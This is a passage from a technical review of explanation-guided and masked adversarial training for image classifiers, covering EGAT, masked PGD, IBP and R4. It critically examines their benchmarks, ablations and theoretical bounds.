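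Attacks with many steps did more damage than FGSM, and accuracy kept falling as the budget grew, which is some evidence against gradient masking. But Chen and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and their results for standard training suggest that they should have. Their Caltech101 network with standard training still classified 38.5% of images correctly under PGD. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on VLCS and Terra Incognita, using three domains at a time. On test images from the training domains, their networks with standard training had an accuracy of 0.0% on both collections under both PGD and AutoAttack, even though the attack budget was 2/255, less than half of EGAT's.

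An unprotected network should do worse under the larger budget, so the attack on EGAT and its baselines may have been weaker than described. Its steps may have been too small. The Caltech101 network's predictions may also have been so confident that the cross-entropy gradient almost vanished, a problem that AutoAttack avoids by using a different loss. Or the limit may have been applied in the wrong units. Programs usually divide colour values by their standard deviation, about 0.225, before passing them to a network pre-trained on ImageNet. A limit of 0.02 applied after this rescaling would allow a change of only 0.0045 in the original image, or about 1 level out of 255. Chen and colleagues give the budget in pixel intensity, so this would be an error in their code.

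The clean accuracies are odd in the same way. In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at 2/255 lowered clean accuracy on Terra Incognita from 86.7% to 71.6% with PGD and to 69.8% with TRADES. EGAT lost an average of only 0.2 points on the same dataset, at a supposedly larger budget. The low weight of EGAT's adversarial loss may explain part of the difference. A weak attack would not necessarily change the ranking of the methods, since they all faced the same one, but it would make figures such as EGAT's 98.2% on Caltech101 too high.

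### The missing baseline

The obvious explanation for EGAT's lead is that it trained on PGD examples and most of its baselines did not. IGN does search for altered images during training, but it was less robust than adversarial training in Chen, Wu and colleagues' own experiments. The adversary in DMADA is a second network trained to tell the domains apart, so it offers no particular protection against altered pixels. The baselines include neither plain PGD training nor TRADES, although EGAT's classification loss and KL term together are the TRADES loss with a KL weight of 0.5.

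Alhamoud and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what such a baseline might achieve. With TRADES and a budget of 2/255, their networks were 63.0% accurate on VLCS and 58.6% on Terra Incognita under AutoAttack. EGAT's averages are 62.8% on VLCS and 50.1% on Terra Incognita, under PGD at about 5/255. The budgets, attacks and training sets all differ, so these figures cannot show which method is better, but ordinary adversarial training does reach similar accuracies on the same kinds of picture, at least with a smaller budget. Almost all of EGAT's baselines are below 20% outside Caltech101 and Location 38.

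A TRADES baseline could also use a higher weight on the KL term. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several weights. Adversarial accuracy rose from 23.6% with EGAT's weight of 0.5 to 34.9% with a weight of 10. Alhamoud and colleagues used a weight of 3. A higher weight usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so a fair comparison would have to report both clean and adversarial accuracy.

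The other half of EGAT's adversarial loss, the distance between saliency maps before and after the attack, probably adds little robustness. The map penalties that Hahnemann and colleagues added to TRADES lowered its accuracy under attack. They also lowered it from 45.5% to 41.0% for PGD training, and from 49.1% to 47.5% for MART, which gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify. Clean accuracy also fell in all three cases. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that penalising or rewarding changes in the map moved adversarial accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They used random noise and a different kind of saliency map, so their result is less comparable to EGAT. Still, the KL term is the most likely source of EGAT's robustness.

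### What happens without the alignment loss

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, training one version of EGAT without the alignment loss and another without the adversarial loss to see what each contributes. The table compares full EGAT with the version trained without the alignment loss. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, and both are in percentage points.

| Domain | Adversarial accuracy, no alignment | Adversarial accuracy, full EGAT | Comprehensiveness, no alignment | Comprehensiveness, full EGAT | Sufficiency, no alignment | Sufficiency, full EGAT |
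|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.3% | 98.2% | 3.4 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 55.7% | 55.7% | 26.3 | 19.7 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 55.2% | 52.2% | 23.5 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 47.6% | 45.2% | 24.8 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| Location 38 | 54.3% | 54.5% | 63.5 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 26.3 |
| Location 43 | 49.6% | 48.3% | 60.5 | 57.0 | 41.9 | 65.5 |
| Location 46 | 42.8% | 42.4% | 37.7 | 58.4 | 33.1 | 52.1 |
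| Location 100 | 62.4% | 55.3% | 59.7 | 86.5 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Average | 58.1% | 56.5% | 37.4 | 42.0 | 28.2 | 34.3 |

EGAT's robustness does not come from the alignment loss, since adversarial accuracy is slightly higher without it. It is much less certain that alignment harms robustness, because more than half of the difference in accuracy comes from Location 100, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. The test sets average about 900 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone.

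In the seven domains other than Caltech101, removing the adversarial loss lowers EGAT's average adversarial accuracy from 50.5% to 17.4%. Standard training averages 9.5%.

Chen and colleagues call the version without alignment "AT-only" and suggest it for users who need robustness but no explanations. The name is misleading because this version still penalises changes in the saliency map under attack and keeps the whole regulariser, which trains on blends of images from the same class and rewards sparse maps. No experiment removes these terms, so the ablation can show the effect of the adversarial loss as a whole, but not the separate effects of its KL term and map distance, or what the regulariser adds.

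The regulariser also makes the comparison with standard training unclear. Chen and colleagues write that they kept the regulariser unchanged throughout the ablation, but the figures for standard training are identical to those in their main results, where standard training uses only the classification loss. If standard training also used only that loss in the ablation, the increase from 9.5% to 17.4% could come from the alignment loss, the blended images or both.

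### Did alignment improve the explanations?

With the alignment loss, EGAT has better comprehensiveness in four of the eight domains and better sufficiency in two. Both improve only on Caltech101, and both get worse on LabelMe, SUN09 and Location 43. Average comprehensiveness is higher with the alignment loss because of Locations 46 and 100, and without those two domains it is slightly lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment loss slightly reduces robustness in some domains but makes explanations much better, citing Caltech101 and Location 46, where comprehensiveness rises from 37.7 to 58.4. The other domains don't support such a general claim.

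Location 46 is also a doubtful example. Comprehensiveness rose by about 21 points, but sufficiency got worse by 19. A network that handles any masked image badly would produce this pattern, because its confidence would fall whether the highlighted pixels or all the others were deleted. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sufficiency scores may instead be high because the maps mark less informative parts of an animal, such as a cat's paws rather than its face. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

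On Caltech101 the sufficiency of 1.4 is excellent, but the comprehensiveness of 9.7 means that the network remains almost as confident after the highlighted pixels are removed. The rest of the picture must contain enough evidence, possibly in the background. The map therefore shows one set of pixels that is sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

The effect of alignment on sufficiency seems to depend on whether the objective also includes the adversarial loss. In the seven domains other than Caltech101, adding alignment to standard training improved average sufficiency from 23.2 to 19.8 (lower is better), but adding it to adversarial training worsened the average from 28.8 to 39.0. Full EGAT, which uses both, therefore had the worst sufficiency of the four versions. The clearest benefit of alignment was in clean accuracy, which rose from 82.4% to 83.7% on average in the same domains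 when Chen and colleagues added alignment to the rest of EGAT.

Chen and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps for three photographs of dogs, before and after a PGD attack. EGAT's maps stay on the dog in all three. SGDrop's maps start on the dog but move away under attack, and the maps from standard training and DRE are scattered even before the attack. Three photographs are little evidence, and EGAT's training directly rewards steady Grad-CAM maps.

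Chen and colleagues did not test the networks with noise in chosen regions, background swaps or worst-group accuracy. These tests matter especially for Terra Incognita because its camera traps stay in one place, so the training and test pictures from a location share the same scenery. If one species visits mainly at night, darkness helps to predict the label in both sets. A network that relies on darkness could still have high clean and adversarial accuracy and a stable saliency map.

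### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A change of dataset breaks some of these links between label and surroundings. Chen and colleagues trained networks on each VLCS dataset and measured clean accuracy on the other three, for twelve settings in all. They left out DMADA and IRM because their earlier results were weak, and ranked the remaining six methods in each setting. EGAT had the best average rank, 2.17 against 2.83 for SGDrop, and never came lower than third, but it ranked first in only four of the twelve settings.

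The ranks may be unreliable because the figures for DRE and SGDrop appear to contain copying errors. Each method has the same score in both directions for three pairs of datasets: Caltech101 and SUN09 (34.75% for DRE and 40.85% for SGDrop), LabelMe and SUN09 (62.34% and 64.63%), and LabelMe and VOC2007 (67.40% and 67.22%). This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. From SUN09 to Caltech101, the other four methods score between 67% and 74%, so the true results for DRE and SGDrop may be far higher than 35% and 41%.

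The table gives the average ranks with and without the six settings that these errors affect.

| Method | Settings won | Average rank, all 12 settings | Average rank, 6 unaffected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGAT | 4 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| SGDrop | 3 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| DRE | 1 | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| IGR | 3 | 3.75 | 3.17 |
| IGN | 1 | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Standard training | 0 | 4.50 | 4.33 |

EGAT keeps its lead in the unaffected settings. The comparison with standard training does not involve the doubtful rows, and EGAT is more accurate in eleven of the twelve settings, averaging 65.9% against 61.5%. This is the paper's best evidence that EGAT's networks learn something that carries over to new pictures.

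The adversarial loss is unlikely to have caused this gain. In Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with either PGD or TRADES reduced clean accuracy on an unseen VLCS dataset from 74.6% to about 69%. The alignment loss or the blended images could be responsible, but Chen and colleagues ran their ablation only within domains. A network trained on many blended images might generalise better without relying more on the object.

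Chen and colleagues also don't report adversarial accuracy for these transfers, or any results for transfers between the Terra Incognita locations. Robustness may not carry over to a new location. The networks that Alhamoud and colleagues trained with TRADES had 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the locations used in training, but 5.5% at a new one.

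## What happens when the training adversary may change only irrelevant pixels?

EGAT's adversary may change every pixel, and a separate penalty uses the guide map. Heo and colleagues (2023) instead use the guide to limit the adversary. A person marks the irrelevant pixels in each training image, such as the calibration patch beside a lesion, and the adversary may change only those. If a network keeps giving the right label however the marked pixels change, it isn't relying on them. The objective contains no saliency map, so training cannot satisfy it by improving the map alone.

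Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $\odot$ multiply two lists entry by entry, so that $m\odot\delta$ is zero on every relevant pixel. Training then minimises

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+m\odot\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the perturbation budget and $\lambda$ sets how much the second loss counts.

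Because the mask protects the object, the budget can be much larger than in ordinary adversarial training. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 could otherwise turn the whole photograph grey, but with a mask it can grey only the background, so the heron stays recognisable. Heo and colleagues tried budgets from 0.03, about the usual 8/255, up to 5. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 already lets the adversary change any background pixel to any colour, so it can erase a bright patch completely.

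### Three ways to approximate the worst change

The way to approximate the maximum with the least computation is to add Gaussian noise to the irrelevant pixels several times and average the loss. Singla and colleagues had already trained networks this way on Salient ImageNet, their version of ImageNet with core and spurious regions marked.

Masked PGD instead searches for a harmful change. It works like ordinary PGD, except that the mask cancels any change to a relevant pixel. Heo and colleagues used seven steps and saw little benefit from more. But PGD can miss the worst change. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network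 classify it as a two.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD finds a lower bound.

1. Replace each irrelevant value $x_i$ with the interval from $x_i-\kappa$ to $x_i+\kappa$. Leave the relevant values fixed, as intervals of zero width.
2. Write each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into a new centre $W\mu+b$ and a new radius $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute weights.
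3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU, to both ends of each interval.
4. Repeat for every layer, until each class score has an interval.
5. Take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and compute the cross-entropy from these.

A small invented network has one core value, 0.5, and one irrelevant value $s$ of 0.6. With a budget of 0.4, the adversary can set $s$ anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0. One hidden unit computes 2 × 0.5 − $s$ + 0.1, so its interval is 0.1 to 0.9. The other computes 0.5 − $s$ + 0.3, so its interval is −0.2 to 0.6, and ReLU raises the lower bound to 0. The "heron" score is the first unit plus 0.4, which is between 0.5 and 1.3. The "egret" score is the second unit, which is between 0 and 0.6. IBP therefore computes the loss for a heron score of 0.5 and an egret score of 0.6, as if the attack had succeeded.

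No attack can succeed here. The heron score falls to 0.5 only when $s$ is 1.0, and the egret score reaches 0.6 only when $s$ is 0.2. The heron score always leads by at least 0.5, so the true worst-case loss is 0.47, but the IBP bound is 0.74. The bound is loose because IBP computes each interval separately, without accounting for the fact that both scores depend on the same $s$.

Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained on this loose bound adapt in ways that make it much tighter. Calculating the bound takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues had to raise the budget gradually from zero to keep training stable. Heo and colleagues do the same, usually up to the largest budget at which training still converges.

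The main obstacle is still scaling to larger images and networks. When Gowal and colleagues let the adversary change the whole image, their best CIFAR-10 network had a verified error of 68.0% at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the verified error was 93.9% at just 1/255. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for networks with fewer than four layers. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the leading methods for certified training now combine an adversarial loss with an IBP loss, because training on upper bounds alone reduces accuracy too much. Heo and colleagues' version predates most of that work.

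### Why a large irrelevant region is difficult

Heo and colleagues' first theorem showed that a shortcut can still change the output when a gradient penalty has worked perfectly at every training point. Their Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for perturbation training, in the same two-feature regression problem:

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

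As before, $\alpha/\beta$ is large for functions that can change quickly. The largest possible change in the shortcut is $\delta_{\max}$, and the largest output is $f_{\max}$. An input is covered if training has brought its loss below a small threshold. The new quantity, the coverage gap $C$, is the greatest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. If the other factors are all 1, a gap of 0.5 allows the output to change by up to 1, and a gap of 0.05 by up to 0.1. Better coverage therefore shrinks the bound without forcing the whole function to be smooth.

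The theorem needs a small correction. Its bound is zero when every input is covered, but covered inputs can still have slightly different outputs, since their losses only have to be small. More importantly, the theorem assumes good coverage without showing that noise, PGD or IBP achieves it.

Proposition 1 shows how coverage can fail. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features equal the label exactly, and one core feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear predictor then gives each irrelevant feature a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the core feature a weight of $K/(D+K)$. With $K=10$, the core feature's weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.50 with 10 and 0.01 with 1,000. The weight falls because the average of many noisy copies is more accurate than the core feature. With 1,000 copies, the average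 has an error of about 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the core feature.

This result applies only to random noise. A worst-case attacker moves all the copies in the same direction, so averaging gives no protection. In this example, if the predictor's weights must add up to 1, exact worst-case training with a budget of 1 would give the copies no weight, however many there were. Masked PGD, however, may settle on a change that is far from the worst when it searches over thousands of irrelevant pixels in a non-linear network.

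As a remedy, Heo and colleagues add Ross and colleagues' masked gradient penalty to the perturbation loss. Proposition 1 can't explain why this helps, because the two methods are the same in a linear model with squared error. There, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the irrelevant features adds $\sigma^2\sum_i m_iw_i^2$ to the average loss, which is exactly a masked gradient penalty, so both methods have the same weakness.

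In a non-linear network trained on Decoy MNIST, the penalty weakened the digit's gradients as well as the decoy's, while perturbation training left the decoy's gradients large. Training with both methods avoided both faults. This may be because the penalty covers every irrelevant pixel in one calculation, while the perturbed images force the network to respond to the digit, since nothing else in them reliably indicates the label.

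### What masked perturbations achieved

The table gives Heo and colleagues' results. Those for the first three datasets are averages over three training runs. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows relative core sensitivity (RCS) multiplied by 100. Heo and colleagues did not run the noise and IBP versions on Salient ImageNet.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient ImageNet (RCS) |
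|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Masked noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| Masked PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| Masked IBP | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| Masked PGD + penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
| Masked IBP + penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

The most striking result is on Decoy MNIST, where the penalty and masked PGD each reach about 50% alone and 95.8% together. In this harder version of the dataset, the decoy in each test image indicates a random incorrect label. The groups are the ten digits.

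This gain needs both a large budget and the gradient penalty. Masked PGD with the penalty reached 95.8% with a budget of 3 but only 30.0% with a budget of 0.1, where masked PGD alone reached 13.6%. Replacing the gradient penalty with one on Integrated Gradients gave 62.1%, and replacing it with one based on contextual decomposition gave 64.2%. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps raised the accuracy of masked PGD from 37.4% to 39.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

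On Plant, the set of leaf photographs, standard networks use the growth medium behind the leaf, so Heo and colleagues filled the background of the test images with one average colour. Masked PGD did slightly better without the penalty (78.5%) than with it (76.7%), although they write that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset. The filled background also resembles the changes made in training. In a harder test with very strong noise in the background, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for standard training, 34.8% for the penalty and 50.8% for masked PGD with the penalty. The last figure is a clear improvement, but random guessing between two classes would give about 50%.

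Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on six classes of Salient ImageNet. Standard training had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 96.4%, but noise in the spurious region lowered it to 87.5%. The same noise lowered the accuracy of masked PGD with the gradient penalty from 94.6% to 93.8%. The gradient penalty alone had the lowest accuracy both without noise (88.3%) and with it (82.2%), although its RCS was higher than that of standard training. The test somewhat favours masked PGD, because masked PGD trains on images with altered spurious regions.

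The skin lesion results are less reassuring than the worst-group figures alone. Together, masked PGD and the penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6% but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%, a tradeoff that could be harmful in a clinic.

Heo and colleagues also removed the patches from benign images by filling them with a uniform, skin-like colour. Masked PGD's accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, close to its 65.4% on benign lesions that never had a patch, so the network apparently still used the patch. Masked IBP's accuracy fell less, from 98.5% to 81.6%. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to PGD's incomplete search, which is plausible, though both results varied by about 17 points between runs.

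The masks may explain part of this failure. Only benign images have patches, so only benign images have masks. The adversary can erase a patch beside a benign lesion but never adds one beside a malignant lesion, so the network never trains on that combination. Heo and colleagues did not test for the more dangerous mistake of classifying a malignant lesion as benign, which Nauta and colleagues found when they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions.

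Dembinsky and colleagues found that images of the clothes alone helped more than map penalties did, which independently supports changing the pixels instead of the map. The gain was clearest for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. It was weaker for a tint over the whole picture, because cutting out the background leaves the tint on the clothes. A masked adversary has the same limitation, since it can't alter a shortcut on the object itself. Training the network to be unsure when the clothes are missing rarely improved accuracy.

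The extra training time is moderate. On ISIC, masked PGD took 4.9 times as long as standard training, and masked IBP took 2.2 times as long. Adding the gradient penalty raised these to 7.0 and 3.5 times.

### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

The gradient penalty misses shortcuts whose effect is flat at the training images. Ghitu and colleagues try to repair the penalty itself. Their method, "robustly right for the right reasons" or R4, penalises the largest masked gradient that an adversary can find near each image:

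$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_xf_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2.$$

In the earlier patch example, the term $3s^2-2s^3$ has zero slope at the training images, where $s$ is 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can reach $s=0.5$, where the slope is 1.5.

R4 has three versions, which parallel those of Heo and colleagues. The random version samples changes to the masked pixels, computes the gradient after each one, and keeps the largest difference from the original gradient. The adversarial version uses PGD to increase this difference step by step. According to Ghitu and colleagues, the adversarial version takes two forward and backward passes per step, compared with one per sample for the random version.

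The certified version extends IBP to gradients by passing intervals forward through the network and then backward. In the heron example, the input to the second hidden unit can be positive or negative, so the slope of its ReLU can be 0 or 1. The slope of the heron score's lead with respect to $s$ therefore lies between −1 and 0. At the original $s$ of 0.6 it is exactly 0, so a penalty on the slope there would be zero. The interval also includes the slope of −1 that occurs when $s$ is above 0.8.

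The objective penalises the size of the gradient, but the random and adversarial versions maximise its change. If the patch adds $2s$ to the score, the slope is 2 everywhere, so the penalty is zero however much the network relies on the patch. The certified formula has the same problem because it measures distance from the original gradient. The printed formulas for the random and adversarial versions also don't apply the mask to the gradient, so they would penalise changes in the object's gradients as well.

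Adding the original gradient penalty would close the main gap, because the gradient at a nearby image can't be larger than the original gradient plus the change between them. The code may already do something like this. If the code instead follows the formulas, R4's results must come from shortcuts whose effect on the output is strongly curved.

Ghitu and colleagues' theory has a separate error. Suppose that the masked gradient never exceeds $\delta^*$ within the adversary's reach. They conclude that changing the masked pixels cannot change the output by more than

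$$\delta^*\|\epsilon\|\big(1+\tfrac12\|\epsilon\|\big).$$

The second term comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. A bound of $\delta^*$ on the gradient does not give the same bound on the Hessian, although they write that it "trivially" does. For example, the function $\sin(100x)/100$ has a slope between −1 and 1 everywhere, but its second derivative reaches 100.

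The conclusion is still true, for a simpler reason. If a function's slope never exceeds $\delta^*$, moving a distance $\|\epsilon\|$ changes its value by at most $\delta^*\|\epsilon\|$. This bound is tighter and needs no Hessian. It requires an upper bound on the gradient, so it isn't available for the random or adversarial version.

Correcting the error undermines the theoretical case for R4 over the earlier method. Ghitu and colleagues argue that masked IBP with a gradient penalty controls the first term but not the second. But masked IBP bounds the class scores over the whole masked region, so it already accounts for any curvature there.

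They also compare the two methods on a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features. Their bound on the irrelevant weights under IBP training grows with $\sqrt k$, but this factor is unnecessary. An attacker who can change each irrelevant feature by up to $\epsilon$ can move the output by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute irrelevant weights. If training limits that movement to $\tau$, the length of the vector of irrelevant weights is at most $\tau/\epsilon$ for any $k$.

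### How well R4 works

The evidence for R4 is therefore experimental. The table gives Ghitu and colleagues' results, with worst-group accuracy in the first four columns. Decoy DERM is a set of skin images to which they added a coloured corner patch.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant | Salient ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 48.5 |
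| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 51.6 |
| Masked IBP + penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% | – |
| R4, random | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% | 62.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 68.5 |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% | – |

On every dataset, at least one version of R4 beat the older methods. On ISIC, the random version reached 78.15%, compared with 70.91% for masked IBP with the gradient penalty. On Salient ImageNet, the adversarial version had an RCS of 68.51, compared with 51.56 for the gradient penalty, and it matched the 99.1% accuracy of standard training.

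No version is best in every case, though. On ISIC, the adversarial version did worse than masked IBP with the penalty. On Plant, the random version also did worse than masked IBP with the penalty, and its accuracy varied by 29 points between runs. The certified version is the most consistent, but its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers. They did not test it with the ResNet-18 on Salient ImageNet because IBP does not scale to networks of that size.

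The comparison also omits masked PGD, with or without the gradient penalty. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, masked PGD with the penalty was their best method on Salient ImageNet, with an RCS of 65.0. R4's lead of nearly 17 points over the gradient penalty alone therefore does not show how it compares with the strongest earlier method.

Figures from the two papers can't settle this. Methods can be compared fairly only within one table, because the same method gets very different results in each paper. The gradient penalty reached 46.2% on Heo and colleagues' Decoy MNIST, where the decoy covers half the image, and 85.4% on Ghitu and colleagues' version, where it covers only a small corner patch. The networks also differ. On ISIC, masked IBP with the penalty reached 65.2% in one paper and 70.9% in the other.

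Ghitu and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much the gradient could change when the masked pixels change. On Decoy DERM, this bound was 1.3 for certified R4 and 2,892 for masked IBP with the penalty. Certified R4 trains on nearly the same quantity, so the difference mainly shows that its training worked as intended. The ISIC results are more informative about the gradient penalty, which brought the bound close to zero for both masked pixels (0.0017) and core pixels (0.002). This fits Heo and colleagues' observation that the penalty can also flatten the network's response to the object.

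### Ignoring a region is different from resisting an attack

Ordinary adversarial training makes a network resist small changes anywhere in the image, including on the bird. Masked training uses the same tools to make the network ignore large changes, but only in a region that somebody has marked as irrelevant. Because the masked adversary never changes the bird, this training does not penalize the network for relying on faint, easily reversed patterns in the feathers.

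Neither paper attacks the whole image. Heo and colleagues write that they focus on avoiding spurious concepts "rather than robustness to adversarial attacks". Ghitu and colleagues measure how far gradients can change in both the core and masked regions, but they don't report accuracy under attack. Their results therefore can't be compared with EGAT's adversarial accuracy.

Masked training might even make the object easier to attack, if the network responds more strongly to it once it can no longer rely on the background. Ghitu and colleagues' results on Decoy MNIST are weak evidence of this. When the core pixels change, the bound on the change in the gradient is 39.4 for certified R4 and 6.4 for masked IBP with the penalty. But the bound is 332 for standard training, so certified R4 may still be harder to attack than an ordinary network, though only attacking the predictions could confirm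 this.

The two aims are compatible in principle. A single adversary could have a large budget $\kappa$ on irrelevant pixels and a small budget $\epsilon$ on the rest:

$$|\delta_i|\le\kappa\,m_i+\epsilon\,(1-m_i).$$

With $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the adversary could replace the water completely while changing the heron's pixels by at most five grey levels. Training against it would use a single loss, with no saliency map, to penalise reliance on both the background and fragile features of the bird. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Ghitu and colleagues tried this.

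## Where can guidance come from when nobody has marked the images?

EGAT compares the saliency map of every training image with a guide map, and a masked adversary requires a map of the irrelevant pixels. Few datasets include such maps. Researchers have therefore taken guidance from the image itself, from the network's own gradients, from a second network, and from masks that people or programs made for some of the images. These sources differ in how much information they provide about what the label means. An outline of a heron separates the bird from the water, whereas a brightness map does so only if the bird is brighter than the water.

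### A greyscale copy of the image

EGAT's default greyscale guide records only how bright each part of an image is. Chen and colleagues argue that it captures coarse contrast and highlights object boundaries, and that brightness often goes with the content of a picture. But suppose a black dog and a bright sky each fill half the picture, with guide values of 0.1 for the dog and 0.8 for the sky. A saliency map with 0.9 on the dog and 0.1 on the sky has an alignment loss of 1.97. With these values swapped, the loss is 0.43, so minimizing the alignment loss on this photograph favors highlighting the sky.

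A white dog on dark grass would reverse the result, and in a night-time flash photograph the animal may well be the brightest thing, so whether the guide is right depends on luck. The guide also ignores the label, so a picture of a dog on a chair gets the same guide whether the label is "dog" or "chair".

Grad-CAM maps are also too coarse to follow the boundaries that Chen and colleagues mention. In a ResNet-50, each position in the map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. At that scale, a greyscale copy of the image retains little more than the average brightness of each square.

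### The network's own gradients

Ismail and colleagues' saliency-guided training needs no guide map. It treats pixels with small gradients as irrelevant, replaces them with random values, and penalises any resulting change in the network's output. *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique, 2024) combines this method with adversarial training. The procedure for each image $x$ with label $y$ is as follows.

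1. Find an adversarial example $x'$.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's output at $x'$ and rank the pixels by it.
3. Replace the lowest-ranked share $k$ of the pixels with random values, which gives a masked image $\tilde x'$.
4. Change the weights to reduce

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first two terms reward the correct label on the original and the attacked image. The third rewards keeping the output the same when the supposedly irrelevant pixels are removed. An earlier combined method by Li and colleagues masks the image before attacking it. Guesmi and colleagues attack first because they want to keep the features that let the network classify an adversarial example correctly. This reasoning has a gap, since the attack searches for images that the network gets wrong. A large gradient on such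 an image shows that the output is sensitive to a pixel, whether or not that pixel helps the network classify the image correctly.

On MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 0.2, standard training reached 16.4% accuracy, saliency-guided training alone 49.1%, Li and colleagues' method 49.0%, and the new combination, with $k=0.3$, 55.7%. On CIFAR-10, the combination gained more than 30% under FGSM with a budget of 0.025. Guesmi and colleagues point out that an earlier study found no such benefit from saliency-guided training.

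Guesmi and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline was very weak, reaching 8.3% in the same MNIST test, about half the accuracy of standard training. They trained it on FGSM examples, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training gives no resistance to PGD at large budgets. In Boopathy and colleagues' experiments, PGD training kept 89.0% accuracy on MNIST at the larger budget of 0.3. The networks differ, but the new combination probably falls well short of what ordinary adversarial training can achieve. Guesmi and colleagues also did not try masking pixels at random, so some of the gain may come from training on images with missing pixels.

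The more basic problem is that the procedure is circular. Suppose a skin cancer classifier already relies on the calibration patch. Its gradients are large on the patch and small on the lesion, so the procedure replaces parts of the lesion with noise and trains the network to give the same answer without them. The network then relies on the patch even more. The adversarial step doesn't prevent this, because a small attack cannot erase the patch.

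This circularity could sometimes break by accident. If the network's response to the patch has levelled off, as in the earlier example where the slope is zero at full visibility, the patch has a small gradient. The procedure then masks the patch and weakens the shortcut. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the network's response, and the method does not check it.

### Maps from another network

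A second network can provide maps that do not depend on the first one's habits. Noack and colleagues' experiments showed that matching the gradient maps of an adversarially trained network gives some robustness. Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, used such a teacher to get better explanations. They trained a ResNet-18 on PGD examples with an L2 budget of 1.5 and computed its SmoothGrad maps $g(x)$. Then they trained a second ResNet-18 with an extra branch, the explainer $E$, which turns the activations $h$ of the last convolutional layer into a full-sized map. The objective was

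$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+0.35\,\|E(h)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The maps were tested with ROAR, which removes the pixels a map ranks as most important and retrains a network on the altered images. Lower accuracy after retraining means a better map. With a robust teacher and 80% of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, the retrained network reached 54.9% accuracy with the explainer's ranking, 63.7% with the teacher's own maps and 82.2% with a random ranking. When the teacher had only standard training, the explainer's ranking gave 81.5%, hardly better than random. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the explainer's ranking gave 19.8% with the robust teacher and 37.9% with the standard teacher, compared with 38.3% for a random ranking.

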